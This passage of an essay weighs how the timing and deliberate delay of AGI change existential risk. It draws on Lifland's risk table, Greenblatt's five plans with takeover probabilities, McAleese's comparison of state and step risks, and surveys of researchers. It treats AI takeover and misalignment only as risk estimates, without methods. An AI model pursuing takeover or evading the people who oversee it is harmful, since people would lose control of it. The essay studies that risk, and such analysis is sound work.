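| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 5% |
| **Total risk** | | **50.45%** | **56.25%** |

The chance of AGI before 2030 rises from 9% to 50%, but the total risk rises by less than six percentage points. Whatever the dates, the total must stay between 45% and 65%, because those are the lowest and highest risks in the table.

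Lifland's reasons explain why the dates matter so little. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of success, split across three possibilities. He put 10% on alignment turning out to be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter. He put another 20% on people solving it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI, and he thought extra time would help most here. The remaining 20% was for technical work combined with a deliberate slowdown. He wasn't sure later arrival would help with that, because the companies in the lead by then might not care about alignment at all.

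He described the forecast as exploratory and the numbers as a very rough translation of his intuitions. By November 2026, he thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so the 2022 probabilities no longer represent his views.

Changing only the dates also ignores that evidence for earlier AGI can be evidence about the danger. METR's finding that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic made forecasters expect earlier dates, and it also raised the probability of a short takeoff. Someone who updated the whole table would probably raise the risk given early arrival too, and the total would then rise by more than six points.

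### Learning that AGI is late and making it late

Lifland's table shows how worried he would be if he learned when AGI would arrive, which is different from how much safer people would be if they delayed it.

Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, and both are equally likely. If it is easy, it arrives in 2030, takeoff is fast and the risk is 60%. If it is hard, it arrives in 2050, takeoff is slow and the risk is 20%. The overall risk is 40%. People who reach 2045 without AGI, and without having tried to stop it, can conclude that it is hard and lower their estimate to 20%. But if AGI is easy and governments hold it back until 2050, it is still easy to build, so the risk is still 60% unless people's work during those 20 years reduces it.

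A commenter under Lifland's forecast described a scenario in which a frightening AI accident in 2025 leads to a ban that holds for 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. AGI then arrives at about the date that someone expecting slow progress would predict, but it is cheaper to build and takeoff is faster. The commenter therefore assigned a higher risk to AGI in 2042 than they would have if they had simply believed that AGI was hard to build.

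Governments that delay AGI for 20 years must have learned to cooperate and monitor one another, which might make them better at handling AGI when it comes. A delay caused by a war or a financial crash would not give them that practice. Lifland's figure for 2040 to 2060 averages over all of these possibilities, so the ten-point gap between 60% and 50% is not an estimate of what a treaty would achieve.

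### Greenblatt's five plans

Estimates for particular plans come closer to showing what a deliberate delay would achieve. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort, Plans A through E.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety work | What they do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Ten years | Invest heavily in safety and keep takeoff slow |
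| B | The US government | One to three years | Concentrate on safety while ahead of rivals |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Spend its lead on safety, then quickly hand the work over to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | Less than in Plan C | Get what safety research they can from AI with limited computing power, and prepare for a handover that might be safe |
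| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Try to persuade more people to act |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. That is a difference of 68 percentage points, compared with 20 between the earliest and latest dates in Lifland's table. The two forecasts measure different outcomes, since an AI takeover might not destroy humanity's future potential, but that is unlikely to explain why the first difference is so much larger.

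Most of the gap probably comes from what Greenblatt's plans include besides time. In Plan A, people have ten years, international cooperation, far more money for safety, and no competitor forcing them to hurry. If a chip shortage delayed AGI by ten years and companies then raced as they do now, people would have the extra time but almost none of the other advantages, so the benefit might be closer to the few points in Lifland's table.

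Together, the two forecasts suggest that later arrival helps a little by itself and could help a great deal if people use the time well. Both are one person's judgement, but the conclusion also makes sense because extra time does not make AI safe unless people use it for research, security or negotiation.

The most effective plan may not be the best one to work on. By Greenblatt's estimates, each percentage point of probability moved from Plan E to Plan A lowers total risk by 0.68 points. But Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which is hard to bring about, and Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He later helped write *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also aims for a ten-year delay.

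### Time before AGI and time with expert-level AI

A year spent waiting for AGI may be worth much less than a year spent with expert-level AI. One reason is that alignment research on early models may not apply if the first superintelligence works very differently (McAleese, 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*). Expert-level AI could also do much of the alignment research itself.

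A delay before AGI could even shorten the more valuable period, when strong systems are available. Lifland noted that this could happen under some assumptions, for example if a compute overhang made takeoff faster.

This could make a delay harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk today is 50%, that research before AGI lowers it by 3% a year, and that research with expert-level AI halves it each year.

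| Arrival of expert-level AI | Time with expert-level AI | Risk when superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 years | 12.5% |
| In 10 years | 2 years | 9% |
| In 10 years | 6 months | 26% |

If the ten-year delay doesn't shorten the time with expert-level AI, it lowers the risk by about three percentage points. If it cuts that time from two years to six months, it doubles the risk. Research before AGI would have to lower the risk by about 10% a year, instead of 3%, to make up for the lost 18 months.

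Bostrom's timing models support a pause after AGI for a similar reason. But if people can't check an expert-level AI's safety research, the years before AGI would be worth relatively more. Carlsmith pointed out that an early slowdown might also make later ones easier.

### Other dangers during a delay

A delay also leaves people without superintelligence's help against other dangers, as Scott Alexander warned. McAleese weighs this cost against the benefit of extra alignment research, using a distinction Bostrom introduced in 2014 between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the chance of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

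McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. He takes most of his other figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks.

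These state risks total about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point of risk that a year of alignment research would remove. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without much added risk.

Step risks from other new technologies are much larger. Ord gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other human-made dangers 1 in 50. Their combined risk is about 8%, close to the 10% he gave for AI. Superintelligence could help people through those dangers if it came first and went well. If it came last, people would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI.

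The best safety argument for hurrying is that a superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, such as pandemics, but McAleese's own estimates give this argument little support in the near term. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year of alignment research still removes about 12 times as much risk as a year's delay adds. Hurrying also helps only if the superintelligence is safe, and with a 50% chance of catastrophe, there is at most an even chance of that.

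Alignment research might also become less productive over time. If it removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year still lowers the risk from 50% to 49%, but each later year lowers it by less. After about 120 years, another year of research would remove less risk than the delay added. So these figures could justify waiting for decades but not for many centuries, as McAleese also concludes.

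The figure of one point a year is a guess, and McAleese says it only needs to be right to within a factor of ten. If it were ten times too high, the annual benefit would be 0.1 points, barely above the 0.08 points from other technologies. The dangers may also be spread unevenly over the century. If AI that already exists makes it much easier to design a pathogen, most of the century's pandemic risk could fall within a few years, and a delay that kept such AI in use would leave people exposed during those years.

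McAleese suggests slowing down other dangerous technologies along with AI, so that people have more time to work on alignment without facing more danger from those technologies. He also worries that a compute overhang would let groups too small to afford a safety team build superintelligence. A war between great powers during the delay could destroy the cooperation that made the delay possible.

### What surveys of researchers can add

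Far more people have given a single estimate of the risk from AI than have said how that risk depends on when advanced AI arrives. AI Impacts carried out its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The researchers estimated the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10% and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

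In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave answers of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is too strong, since about half gave at least 10%, which would be an alarming risk in any other industry. But he is right that the median doesn't represent a consensus.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question had a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. Over the same period, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. This is weak evidence that researchers became more worried because they expected AI sooner, since the average risk rose by only about two points. The median probably doubled because many people answer in round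 numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it from 5% to 10%.

Several things could bias these results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take the later survey and got usable answers from 1,580. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a major AI research association, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk.

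If people like Dietterich tend to drop out, the answers will be too high. AI Impacts checks whether wording matters by randomly giving people different versions of the question, one of which covers only the next hundred years. Its *FAQ* reports that all three versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is good evidence that small changes in wording make little difference, but it can't correct for who chooses to answer.

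Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put a similar question to their audience, the average answer was already 50.5% before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked people to pick from ranges.

Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%, for differing definitions of doom. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two high estimates that are hard to compare. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

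Williams's condition matters for the question of delay because most other estimates leave it out. A commenter under Hanania's post suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Someone who estimates 5% for that reason might agree with Williams about what would happen without a slowdown. Their low estimate would then be a reason to support restrictions, though readers could easily take it to mean that restrictions are unnecessary.

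In a newer survey, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading AI models, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This suggests that many of them see some benefit in delay, but people can want a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting jobs. The finding gives no estimate of how much a delay would lower the risk.

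### Why experience can't settle the estimates

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Grey and Segerie report that the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% and that the best model reached 50.3%. Steinhardt's own forecast for the following year was much better, and the actual score fell close to the middle of his range.

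Nobody can use past cases to learn about the risk from superintelligence, because there have been none yet and there may only ever be one. Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

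The usual way to score a forecast would also favour optimists. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by a certain date and another gives 60%. If humanity survives, they score 0.01 and 0.36. If humanity goes extinct, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.16, but nobody would be left to calculate them, so the lower forecast gets the better score whenever scoring is possible.

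Even then, the result would prove little about who was right. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 40%. If someone had trusted the two equally beforehand, survival should raise their confidence in the first from 50% to only about 69%.

Forecasters could at least find out where they disagree about delay by filling in two versions of Lifland's table, one for AGI that arrives late because it is hard to build and one for AGI that governments hold back. They could also state how long people would have with expert-level AI in each case. Nobody could check the final column, but they could test some of the reasons behind it within a few years, such as how quickly alignment methods improve or whether countries keep an agreement.
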